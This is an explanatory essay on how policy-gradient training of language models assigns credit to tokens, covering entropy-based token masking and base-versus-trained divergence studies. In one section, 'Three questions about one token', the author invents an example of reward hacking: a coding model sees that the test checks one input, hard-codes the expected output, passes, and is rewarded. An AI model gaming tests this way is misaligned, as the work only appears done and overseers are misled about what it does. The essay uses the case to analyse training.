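# Which tokens and positions account for what policy-gradient training changes in a language model

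## How one reward reaches every token of a rollout

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a large language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces the base model. It then writes answers, and developers score them and adjust its weights (the stored numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use this stage to improve mathematics and programming, but it also affects when a model refuses a request, how readily it flatters, and whether it solves a programming task or only gets past the tests.

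The score usually covers a whole text, which can run to thousands of words. Yet several studies comparing models before and after policy-gradient training find that their predictions differ at only a minority of positions, and that only a minority of the weights have changed. If so, it might be possible to trace a learned behavior to particular words in the training texts rather than whole texts. Whether that works depends first on how training converts one score into weight changes.

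### From a score to a sum over tokens

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. A rollout, or episode, is one complete text that the model generates during training and receives a reward for. As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy (the model under training) generates completions to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer takes gradient steps on the weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead, commonly giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

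Training tries to raise the expected reward. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, $R(y)$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes it. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises $J$ fastest, is an average over rollouts that the model itself samples:

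$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

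The full reward $R(y)$ multiplies every token's term in the policy gradient, because no step of the derivation divides it among the tokens.

In practice a baseline $b$, roughly the reward one would expect on this prompt, comes off the reward first. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) includes the short proof that this does no harm. The probabilities at a position add up to one whatever the weights are, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero there, and any number that multiplies them all equally drops out of the average. The difference $A = R(y) - b$ is the advantage, and the policy gradient for one rollout is then

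$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Lambert explains that a policy-gradient update computes the direction that makes each token more likely, then scales that direction by how good the result was. A negative advantage makes the token less likely.

### Four rollouts under GRPO

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network to save memory and computation. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, then divides by their standard deviation:

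$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If a model produces four rollouts on one problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct rollout therefore has advantage $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four advantages sum to zero.

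Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the correct texts and that of the wrong ones. In the example, this is 0.433 times the difference between the gradient of the one correct text and the mean gradient of the three wrong ones. GRPO therefore learns from contrast within the group, and if all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that GRPO's objective should not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the rollout. Removing these divisions changes how much each prompt and each rollout weighs but does not change how credit is split among the tokens within a rollout.

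*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an output the same advantage, which is the output's normalized reward. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that with a reward only at the end and one baseline per prompt, the advantage does not depend on the token's position. If the correct rollout above opens with a pleasantry, the pleasantry gets +1.73, the same as the line that solved the problem. If a wrong rollout has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, all ten get −0.58.

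Other designs vary the advantage within a rollout. PPO does this with a second network, and process rewards do it by scoring intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this work, counts 56 core methods for assigning credit to units ranging from single tokens to segments, whole turns and separate agents.

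However, equal advantages do not produce equal changes, because the other factor in each term differs from token to token. A model turns a raw score for each vocabulary item into a probability, and differentiating that step shows that the push on the chosen token's raw score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999 and 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, which is five hundred times as large. Tokens that already had a high probability therefore contribute little, whatever their advantage. We should expect some concentration of the change from this alone, so finding it does not show that training singled out the tokens that mattered for the answer.

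If the choice of token at some position has no effect on the chance of a reward, the upward and downward pushes on each alternative cancel on average over many rollouts, by the same argument that removes the baseline from the expected gradient. Irrelevant tokens therefore do not drift steadily in one direction. The pushes do not cancel in a single update, though. If only one rollout is correct, the pleasantry that happened to open it becomes slightly more likely. The uniform advantage is best thought of as a very noisy signal about each token, and averaging over many samples can remove the noise.

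### When the model has moved since it wrote the text

The sums above hold exactly for the first gradient step after the rollouts are sampled. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, and a lemma in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) states that the reward part of the GRPO gradient is then the plain token sum. Other recipes take several steps on the same rollouts, and by the second step the model has changed slightly since it generated them. To correct for this, the objective multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it.

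Without a constraint, this objective would reward very large updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, therefore added clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range from $1 - \varepsilon$ to $1 + \varepsilon$. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to raise the probability of a rewarded token that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.012. For a rewarded token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

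That example comes from *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University whose algorithm, also called DAPO, appears in much of the research on token-level change. Its "clip-higher" rule keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. DAPO also discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and it averages the loss over all tokens in the group instead of within each rollout first, so that a token in a long rollout counts as much as a token in a short one. Ratios and clipping make tokens contribute unequally, but the differences reflect how far each token's probability has moved since sampling. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that they don't show which action earned the reward.

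### Measuring uncertainty and disagreement

Two measurements on next-token distributions recur throughout this research. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is at one position. If the candidate tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

here with natural logarithms. For a near-certain choice, 0.99 against 0.01, it comes to about 0.056. For an even choice between two tokens it is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

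Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and measured the entropy at more than a million positions. At about half of them it was below 0.01, so the model was surer than in the 0.99 example. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is slightly below the entropy of an even two-way choice. Wang and colleagues call the tokens at these high-entropy positions forking tokens, since the text could go in different directions there, and argue that most of the effect of training comes from them. They stress that entropy is a property of the position, so a word like "the" can appear both where the model is nearly certain and where it is unsure. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that entropy can also be high where the model is only choosing between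 two phrasings, with little effect on whether the answer is right.

Entropy describes one model. To compare two, researchers run both over the same text and ask at each position how far their next-token distributions differ. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $P$ for the base model's distribution, $Q$ for the trained model's and $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$ for their average,

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j Q_j \log \frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

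Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two models agree and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they share no candidate tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses it instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is symmetric, a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average, and it stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability. The study treats values above 0.1 as high, and a divergent position is one with such a value.

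A position can have low entropy and high divergence, or the reverse. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training reverses them. The entropy is 0.325 both before and after, but the divergence is about 0.37. If training instead moves two equally likely tokens to 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy stays high, but the divergence is only 0.005.

### Three questions about one token

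"Which tokens matter?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them. An invented example helps distinguish them. A coding model must write a function that converts durations into minutes, and the only test checks that "1h30m" gives 90. Three of four rollouts attempt a general parser, and each has a bug. The fourth reads, "Let's see. The parser still fails. The test only checks 1h30m, so I will return 90 for that input," and its code does that and passes. One rollout again earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, so every token of the fourth rollout, from "Let's" to the last bracket, receives an advantage of +1.73.

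*Credit for reward* is how much a token raised or lowered the reward of its own rollout. To estimate it, one can stop the text just before and just after the token, have the model finish it many times from each point, and compare how often the test passes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, do this for segments of text. They cut each rollout at five points, sample up to four continuations from each cut, and credit each segment with the change in success rate from its start to its end. (They also use "credit" for the number that multiplies a token's gradient in the update, which under plain GRPO is the advantage.) If 30 percent of continuations pass when the text stops at "so I will", and 95 percent pass once "return" is added, then "return" gets most of the credit. "Let's see" gets none, and the code gets little because it nearly follows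 from the sentence before it.

The *place of change* is the set of positions at which the trained model behaves differently from the base model. Finding it requires only the two models and a text, not the reward. The models might well diverge at "return". They might also diverge at "test", where the base model would have continued with the parser, or at "Let's", if that opening happened to appear in several rewarded rollouts and the noise never averaged out. In that last case, training would have changed the model at a token that contributed nothing to the reward.

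*Training cause* refers to the training tokens whose gradients produced a given change in behavior. If the model now special-cases tests on tasks it has never seen, the gradient at "return" in this rollout may have contributed, but so may gradients from quite different tasks thousands of steps earlier. All positions share one set of weights, so an update computed at one token alters predictions at others. Inspecting the finished text therefore can't identify which gradients were responsible. The direct test is to leave some gradients out, train again and see whether the behavior still appears. Wang and colleagues did this for mathematical accuracy by restricting updates to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Influence scores avoid retraining by estimating how much a piece of training data changed a chosen measure of behavior.

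One rollout that special-cases one test does not establish a disposition, which is a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as refusing, flattering or exploiting a flawed test. To establish one, an evaluator has to compare how often the base model and the trained model do it over many tasks. This makes dispositions harder to trace than accuracy. In mathematics, the behavior under study, a correct answer, is also what the checker rewards. In the invented example, the checker returned 1 because a test passed, and a working parser would have earned the same 1, so a token's credit for reward cannot by itself identify what taught the model to cheat.

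## The view that high-entropy tokens do most of the work

Most later work uses an experiment by Wang and colleagues as its reference point. They restricted updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and on larger models this beat ordinary training on every token. They conclude that these tokens drive nearly all of the improvement in reasoning from RLVR. Their argument starts before any training, with the text that models write.

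### Which words are uncertain

The entropy measurement described above, in which about half of all positions were below 0.01 and only a fifth were above 0.672, used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US competition with 30 problems a year. To find the tokens with the highest and lowest average entropy, Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times over all its occurrences, then listed the top and bottom hundred.

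The tokens with the highest entropy are words that connect steps of reasoning. Some change direction ("wait", "however", "unless"), some introduce a conclusion or reason ("thus", "since", "because"), and others begin a derivation ("suppose", "assume", "define"). The tokens with the lowest entropy are word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, which the preceding text nearly determines. This suggests that a few tokens set the direction of an argument and the rest complete it, although high entropy can also reflect a trivial choice, such as "company" or "company's" in an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025).

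Wang and colleagues also tested this idea without training, by changing the temperature during decoding. Temperature is the number by which the sampling program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The researchers varied the temperature at forking tokens, meaning positions with entropy above 0.672, while holding it at 1 elsewhere, and then did the reverse. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forking tokens improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could make the model write nonsense.

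Arithmetic explains part of this asymmetry. At a temperature of 0.5, a choice of 0.99 against 0.01 becomes 0.9999 against 0.0001, so sharpening it can do little harm. At a temperature of 2, the unlikely token's chance rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent at each of the thousands of such positions in a rollout. The test's more informative result is that extra variety at the uncertain positions helped.

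They then asked whether training changes which positions are uncertain. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO, had the final model answer every benchmark question 16 times, and ran earlier versions of the model over the same texts. For each version, they marked the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy. At the end of training, step 1360, the base model and the trained model shared 86.67 percent of these positions. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 20 percent. The overlap fell in two drops, from 98.7 to 93.0 percent between steps 112 and 160 and from 93.0 to 87.5 percent between steps 800 and 864, and changed little in between.

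Positions that were already uncertain in the base model gained the most entropy during training, while the entropy of the others barely changed. So the forks mostly exist before reinforcement learning starts. The work on divergent positions addresses the separate question of how much the model's choices at these forks changed.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The training experiment adds one factor to DAPO's objective. Write $H_{i,t}$ for the entropy at token $t$ of rollout $i$, $r_{i,t}$ for the importance ratio, $A_i$ for the rollout's advantage and $|y_i|$ for its length. The masked objective is

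$$J_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_i \sum_t \mathbf{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\, \min\big( r_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i \big) \Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]$ equals 1 for tokens whose entropy is at least the threshold $\tau$ and 0 for the rest. Sampling, scoring and advantages are the same as in ordinary DAPO. The program then ranks the tokens from all rollouts in the batch by their entropy under the current weights and sets $\tau$ so that only the top 20 percent contribute to the gradient.

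Because the threshold applies to the whole batch, a rollout where the model is often uncertain can keep far more than a fifth of its tokens, and one where it is mostly confident can keep far fewer. The mask also doesn't depend on how much each token contributed to the reward, so in the earlier coding example, "return" would keep its update only if the model was unsure at that point. Predictions at masked positions still change, because all positions share the same weights.

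Wang and colleagues applied this to the Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They split each batch of 512 prompts into 16 gradient steps and capped rollouts at 20,480 tokens. The comparison runs used ordinary DAPO with the same settings. Each model then answered every problem 16 times on six mathematics benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, AMC 2023 (an easier US competition), MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

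| Base model | Tokens in the update | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |

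The advantage grows with model size, from half a point on the 8B model to about four points on the 32B model, and is concentrated on the hardest tests. On the 32B model, the two years of AIME problems account for about three quarters of the rise in the average, while MATH500 rose by 0.52 points and Minerva by 0.12. I therefore read the headline gains of 7.71 and 11.04 points as a result about 60 difficult problems.

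The masked models' answers are also longer, by 24 percent at 32B and 61 percent at 14B. After further training with a limit of 29,696 tokens, the masked 32B model's AIME 2024 score rose again, to 68.12.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens that counted toward each update. On the 8B model, keeping the 10, 20 or 50 percent of tokens with the highest entropy gave similar results. On the two larger models, going from 20 percent down to 10 lowered performance slightly, and going up to 100 lowered it considerably more. In the most telling experiment, they trained the 8B model on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. Its performance fell substantially, even though four times as many tokens contributed to each update as in the 20 percent run.

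The benefit also appeared outside the training subject. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 32B models trained on mathematics with only the highest-entropy 10 or 20 percent of tokens beat the one trained on all tokens.

The researchers had less success with Llama-3.1-8B, a model outside the Qwen family. When they applied DAPO directly to its base model, it reached about 1 percent accuracy on the training problems and often repeated words. They therefore first trained it to imitate 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, then used the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. The masked version still did better, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers call the result less convincing.

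### Why a fifth might be enough

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so a model that settles early on one way of solving problems stops discovering better ones. They tracked the average entropy over all tokens during training and found it highest when they updated the model using only the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy. Using the top 10, 50 or 100 percent gave lower average entropy from early in training until performance began to level off, and using the bottom 80 percent gave the lowest. In their account, updates at high-entropy tokens keep the model trying several lines of reasoning, while updates elsewhere contribute little to exploration or reduce it.

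The 8B model fits this account poorly, because its entropy differed between the 10, 20 and 50 percent runs but its accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit from more exploration.

Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to carry over to unseen tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate written answers) tends to memorize. Wang and colleagues propose that forking tokens may be the reason. Imitation pushes each prediction toward the single token in the example and away from the alternatives, while their reinforcement-learning runs kept or even raised the entropy at the forks. The LiveCodeBench result is compatible with this hypothesis but doesn't test it. They also argue that an "entropy bonus", which rewards uncertainty everywhere, disturbs the positions where the model should be certain.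 They prefer DAPO's clip-higher rule, because the tokens whose probability it allows to rise further tend to be high-entropy ones.

A more mathematical argument for the view comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of the chance of a correct answer over the tokens the model might choose there. It is zero if every choice leads to the same chance of success. They show that it splits into two factors,

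$$\nu = C \kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $C$ is the probability that two independent draws at the position give different tokens, and $\kappa$ is half the average squared gap in success between two such different tokens. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so that $\kappa = 0.32$. At an even choice, $C = 0.5$ and the forking value is 0.16. At 0.99 against 0.01, $C$ is about 0.02 and the forking value is about 0.006, some 25 times smaller with exactly the same stakes. A position where the model is nearly certain therefore can't hold much forking value, however important the word. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives a related bound and takes it as one reason why a minority of tokens could drive reasoning, though its method replaces the hard cutoff with gradual weights.

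There are many low-entropy positions, however, so their small contributions add up. Zhao and colleagues measured how much by stopping Qwen3-8B-Base at sampled positions, trying several next tokens and finishing the solution many times from each. The 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in a rollout accounted for 68 percent of the forking value in correct rollouts and 63 percent in wrong ones. This supports the idea that what the previous section called credit for reward is concentrated at uncertain positions, but about a third of that credit belongs to tokens that the mask discards.

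The factor $1-p$ scales each token's push, and its average over the tokens the model might sample is exactly $C$. Zhao and colleagues found that $C$ falls exponentially down a rollout's entropy ranking, halving every 11 percent of the ranks in correct rollouts and every 16 percent in wrong ones. If those curves hold over the whole rollout, the top 20 percent of tokens supply about 70 percent of the total push in correct rollouts and 60 percent in wrong ones under ordinary training. Dropping the other tokens would then remove only 30 to 40 percent of the push. That makes it much less surprising that the masked model performs as well as the one trained on all tokens, though it doesn't explain why the larger masked models outperform their unmasked counterparts.

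One possible explanation for the difference is response length. The tokens that end a solution and box the final answer have low entropy, and ordinary training reinforces them in every correct rollout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that concentrating the update on forks weakens this pressure to finish, so reasoning grows longer. This helps on AIME, but more rollouts reach the length limit without an answer. On this reading, some of the gain comes from longer reasoning and has little to do with better choices at the forks.

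### Replications inside and outside mathematics

Other groups, besides Zhao and colleagues, have repeated the comparison. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on text and on images, and *EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) reports results on hardware design. The table gives percentage scores, with the test in the third column.

| Replication | Model trained | Test | All tokens | Top 20% |
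|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 23.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AIME 2024 | 19.98 | 21.38 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Five visual-reasoning tests | 56.53 | 56.24 |
| Shi and Gao | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | VerilogEval-Machine | 72.7 | 72.9 |
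| Shi and Gao | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | VerilogEval-Human | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Shi and Gao | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | RTLLM | 62.0 | 68.9 |

A replication by Zhao and colleagues supports the finding that training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens is enough for mathematics. They used the original team's released script with fewer prompts per step, and masking out the other tokens raised scores by about six points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, more than the original team saw at this model size. However, the comparison used only one run per method. When they repeated ordinary DAPO with the training problems in three different orders, the scores had a standard deviation of 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025, so a six-point gain from a single run is suggestive at best.

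The same study found that the result can depend on an apparently minor choice, whether the entropy threshold is pooled across the batch or set within each rollout. When the researchers applied the selection rule with their own DAPO settings and a pooled threshold, scores fell below those of ordinary DAPO on all three tests, to 74.1, 19.3 and 14.9. Selecting the top 20 percent of tokens within each rollout instead raised them to 82.5, 32.2 and 26.3. Zhao and colleagues argue that a pooled threshold moves credit between rollouts, because long, uncertain and mostly wrong ones keep most of their tokens while short correct ones lose theirs. The released script also pools the threshold, but over 32 rollouts at a time, and it differs in its warm-up, weight decay and answer checking. It is unclear which of these differences prevented a similar drop.

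None of these comparisons shows that selecting tokens by entropy works better than selecting them at random. Jin and colleagues tested this by including a setting that keeps a random fifth of the tokens, with three training runs per setting. On AIME 2024, the random fifth averaged 16.42, compared with 21.38 for the highest-entropy fifth and 19.98 for all tokens. Every random run scored below every run in the other two settings, but the scores of those two settings overlapped. The evidence that selection by entropy beats random selection is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats using all tokens.

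Even training on a random 80 percent of tokens gave an average score of only 17.40. It is hard to see why dropping one token in five would lower the score that much, since a random mask adds noise to the update but leaves its average direction unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues train on all tokens but weight each one by its entropy rank within the rollout. Their method scored 33.8 on AIME 2024. Shuffling the ranks lowered the score to 25.5, about the level of ordinary DAPO, and reversing them, so that the most confident tokens counted most, lowered it to 17.6. These controls agree with the original team's poor result from training on the bottom 80 percent of tokens by entropy.

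Entropy may still not be the best way to choose. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, start from a tension with other work, which warns that improbable tokens produce large, unstable gradients and should not dominate training. An entropy mask lets many such tokens through, because improbable tokens tend to appear where the model is uncertain. Their index compares the sampled token's probability $p$ with the entropy $H$ at its position:

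$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\log p}{H}.$$

The score is 0 when the token is as surprising as the average token at that position, close to 1 when it was nearly certain, and strongly negative when it was very unlikely. Keeping only tokens with scores in a middle range removes the predictable tokens, as the 80/20 mask does, and also the extremely surprising ones. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, Lv and colleagues report that this consistently beat the 80/20 rule and gained two to three points over GRPO. Most of them work at Alibaba, as do many of the original team, so this is more a refinement by a related group than an independent check.

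Shi and Gao ran the only replication outside the Qwen family, and it is also outside mathematics. They trained a DeepSeek model to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and rewarded code that compiles, has the right interface and behaves as specified. The entropy profile looks similar to the one in the Qwen studies. More than 80 percent of tokens had entropy below 0.15. Uncertainty was concentrated at keywords that govern control and timing, such as "if" and "always", and there was almost none at module headers or port lists.

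The training results are weaker support for this view. The mask, here with a threshold for each rollout, changed scores on the two larger tests by less than a point. The 6.9-point gain on RTLLM amounts to two of its 29 problems. The scores also vary unevenly with the threshold. Keeping the top 40 percent of tokens gave 67.8 on VerilogEval-Machine, worse than keeping either 20 percent or everything, and the best RTLLM score (72.4) came from keeping the top 80 percent. These results show only that training on a fifth of the tokens did no harm.

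The right fraction probably varies between model families too. Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly $C$ falls from the highest-entropy tokens to the lowest in eight models. It halves every 7 to 11 percent of the ranks in the Qwen models, but every 27 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the same calculation as before, the top 20 percent of tokens would account for about 44 percent of the push in that Llama model, so a mask that kept only those tokens would discard more than half of it. Results on Qwen are therefore a poor guide to how the same cutoff would affect other models.

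The clearest exception so far is reasoning about images. Jin and colleagues found that a model averaged 56.24 over five visual benchmarks after training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens, 56.04 after training on a random fifth, and 56.53 after training on all tokens. The model averaged about 52.2 before training, so the random fifth produced nearly nine tenths of the gain from training on all tokens. Here, at least, good results from training on only the high-entropy tokens are not evidence that those tokens are special.

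To find out why entropy lost its advantage, they compared the model's predictions for the original image with those for a noisy copy, and marked the positions where the noise mattered most. The top fifth of tokens by entropy included only 59 percent of the top fifth by dependence on the image. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports a similar result for video, where the entropy rule misses nearly half of the tokens that depend on what the video shows. This is probably because a clear picture rules out the alternatives. When an image clearly marks an angle as 40 degrees, the model writes "40" with high confidence, so the token has low entropy even though misreading the angle would make the answer wrong.

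## The view that the change lies wherever the two models disagree

Comparing the base model with the trained one is a more direct way to find where training acted than measuring entropy, which can only suggest where it might act. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* makes this comparison in the most detail. It finds that the two models make nearly the same predictions at most positions. When the base model writes an answer but the trained model supplies the tokens at a small share of positions, the result is about as accurate as the trained model's own answers.

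### Scoring two models on the same text

The team had the trained model answer each AIME problem 32 times, then ran both models over every answer and computed the divergence between their predictions at each position. Both models receive the same preceding text, so earlier differences in wording can't cause a difference at a later position. Since the trained model wrote the text, the divergence measures how much the base model's predictions would have to change for it to write the same text.

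The team mainly compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a public recipe that uses GRPO. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Smaller Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B showed similar patterns, as did answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

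The sampling method raises the share of zeros. The team generated text with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 70 percent, and computed the divergences on these truncated distributions. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and training raises it to 0.99. Both truncated distributions then contain only that token, so the divergence is zero, whereas on the full distributions it would be about 0.08. When the team repeated the measurement with estimated full distributions, the vast majority of positions still hardly differed. Truncation therefore does not explain the sparsity, but the exact percentages apply only to this sampling setting.

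A high share of near-zero positions is also not very surprising, because about half of all positions had almost no entropy in the earlier measurement on Qwen3-8B. A trained model could hardly differ from the original at those positions without misspelling words or miscopying numbers. Comparisons between training methods are more informative than the raw percentage.

DAPO uses the clip-higher rule and has no penalty for drifting from the base model. Either could explain why it changed more positions than SimpleRL. To isolate the effect of clipping, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO under two upper clipping limits, 0.2 and 0.28. Training with the 0.2 limit changed fewer positions, but the most divergent ones diverged further than they did with 0.28.

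Average divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly near the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early peak to the choice of an overall approach and the late rise to how the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses vary widely, with isolated spikes throughout. The token itself is also a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" is among the most frequent words at divergent positions, but nearly all of its occurrences have low divergence.

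The team also tracked the divergence through a 200-step DAPO run on the 7B model by scoring earlier checkpoints on the final model's answers. The largest divergences grew fastest, so the change became more concentrated as training went on. The set of divergent positions moved toward the final set slowly at first, then sharply near the end. The positions where a model differs from its base early in training therefore only weakly predict where it will differ at the end.

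### Denser changes after imitation

To test whether any further training changes only a few predictions, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B by supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model diverged from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and its divergence was higher along the whole response. It also promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability more often than the DAPO model did.

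Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had already found a similar contrast with a simpler measure called rank shift. The trained model writes an answer, and the researchers look up each token's rank among the base model's candidates. If a token is the trained model's first choice and the base model's third, its rank has shifted by two. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, either with GRPO or by imitating correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The average rank shift was 0.98 after GRPO and 10.6 after imitating solutions written without a long reasoning phase.

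In one word problem, 15 tokens in the GRPO model's answer had shifted, compared with 390 in the answer of a model trained to imitate long reasoning. These are counts, so a longer answer has more chances to contain shifted tokens. The difference also appeared outside mathematics. When the models wrote a resignation email, 14 tokens shifted in the GRPO model's answer, mostly ones related to the request. In the imitating model's answer, 158 shifted, including repeated uses of "wait" and "alternatively" that belong to mathematical reasoning. The GRPO model also moved less on instructions than on mathematics, the subject it had trained on. Its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model was 0.019 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.084 on MATH500. After imitation of the shorter solutions, the figures were 0.283 and 0.372.

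Two other studies found a similar pattern. *SRFT* (2025) measured how token probabilities in Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed after each kind of training. The changes clustered near zero after reinforcement learning and were much larger after imitation. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that GRPO shifted very few tokens, mostly words involved in computation and reasoning, while many of the shifts after imitation concerned presentation.

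These comparisons change two things at once. GRPO replaces imitation with a reward, and it also trains on the model's own text, in which every token was likely enough for the model to sample it. The imitation runs used text from other models, and some of the extra change may come from learning those models' habits of phrasing. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers would help separate the two effects, but neither the Qwen team nor Huan and colleagues did this.

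### Swapping tokens between the models

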